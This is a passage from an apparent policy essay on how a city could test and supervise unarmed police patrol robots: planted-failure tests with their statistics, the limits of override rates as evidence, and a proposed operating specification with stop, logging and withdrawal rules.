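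A department can measure each step in a simulator. Officers press one button as soon as anything looks wrong. In some trials the screen then goes blank and they have to say what the robot is doing and what will happen next. In the others they try to stop it, and the software compares the moment the robot halts with the last moment at which halting would have helped. The results show what to fix:

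| Change | Notices | Understands | Acts in time | Prevents harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Better alarm | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 56% |
| Clearer display | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 60% |
| Slower robot | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 68% |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90% |

These figures are illustrative, but the pattern is general. A perfect alarm achieves little if the officer has no time to respond to it.

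Suppose the city wants to be 95% confident that supervisors catch more than 95% of planted failures. It needs to plant 59 independent failures, and the supervisors must catch every one. If the true catch rate were only 95%, the chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 4.8%. With 58 failures, the chance would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit.

Good supervisors would often fail that test. A team that really catches 99% of failures would still miss at least one of the 59 about 45% of the time. A fairer test would use 124 failures and allow up to two misses. It gives the city the same protection, and a 99% team passes it about 87% of the time.

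The hardest requirement is that the tests be independent. Showing one tired officer 59 versions of the same wrong turn in one evening is closer to one test than to 59. The planted failures should vary in kind, place and light, and different officers should face them at different points in their shifts, without knowing when. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of failure that were planted, and it describes the team as a whole rather than each officer. If airports are a guide, officers will also do somewhat worse on the street than in the test.

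The trial should test the robots in an emergency as well as in ordinary conditions. After the San Francisco outage, Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand some proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). A police department could cut the radio link to every robot at once on a closed site and see where they stop.

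### What a low override rate hides

A vendor may offer a much cheaper form of evidence, which is that officers hardly ever overrule the software. This figure means nothing by itself. Suppose two supervisors each review 1,000 recommendations to send a patrol:

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones he overrules | 20 | 10 |
| Correct ones he overrules | 0 | 10 |
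| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors he catches | 100% | 10% |

A supervisor who catches every mistake made by good software can have the same approval rate as one who approves nearly everything from bad software. To tell them apart, the department has to know how many recommendations were wrong, either by planting errors itself or by having someone else review a random sample afterwards.

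Changes over time are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay the same, or that take no longer when the case is more complicated. Either pattern could also mean that the officer has become good at the job, so these signs justify testing him but don't prove that he has stopped paying attention.

### A specification for an unarmed patrol robot

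A city could combine these measures as follows for the robot in the shopping district. The numbers are proposals that the city should adjust after its own trials.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| May do alone | Drive approved routes at up to 1 m/s, and at up to 0.5 m/s within 3 m of a person or beside parked cars; steer around obstacles; stop; play recorded warnings |
| Needs an officer's approval | Leave the route; follow anyone; send a patrol to a person it has flagged; move again after an emergency stop |
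| May never do | Carry a weapon; touch, chase or block a person |
| What stops it | Its own sensors; the supervisor; an officer on foot with a separate transmitter; a button on its body |
| If the link fails | Slows after half a second; after 3 seconds, creeps to the nearest safe place or, if the path is not clear, stops and can be pushed |
| Supervision | One officer watches at most two robots and has no other duties, in turns of 20 minutes; if one robot needs him for over 30 seconds, the other goes to a safe place |
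| Log | Every command, alert, stop and near-miss; what the officer's screen showed and how long he took; link delays; the number of robots he was watching; the software version |
| Before launch | The team misses no more than 2 of 124 varied planted failures, and an outside tester confirms the result |

The lower speed near people is based on the crash tests. When the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, a child can walk towards it at about 0.9 m/s before the closing speed reaches 1.41 m/s, where the simulated risk of a skull fracture is 5%. A running child will exceed that closing speed even if the robot has stopped, so the robot also needs a rubber covering. The ban on touching and blocking people follows the Policing Project's *Force*, but omits its exceptions for rescues and hazards because this robot is not equipped to judge them.

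When the software flags a person, the officer judges the video before seeing the software's label. If the officer doesn't respond to the alert, no one is sent. The department should expect to miss a few real incidents because of this rule, but it can reduce the number by passing unanswered alerts to a second officer after a minute.

The inspector general holds a copy of the log, so that the department cannot lose it after an injury. Any of these results takes every robot of that model off the street:

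- A robot injures someone, or touches a child at any speed.
- A stop command fails once, in service or in a test.
- A stopped robot delays an emergency crew.
- Anyone installs a software update that affects movement or alerts before the outside tester has repeated the launch test.
- The supervisors miss more than 5 of the last 100 planted failures.

The last threshold, more than 5 misses in 100, is a compromise between false alarms and late alarms. If the team still catches 99% of errors, it will almost never exceed the threshold by bad luck. If its catch rate has fallen to 90%, the rule will take the robots out of service about 94% of the time. At 95%, it will do so about 40% of the time, which is annoying for the department but reasonable when the team is close to the limit.

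The robots return to service when the cause of the problem is known and the team has passed the launch test again. The inspector general should make that decision, because the patrol commander has shifts to fill and therefore an incentive to bring the robots back quickly.
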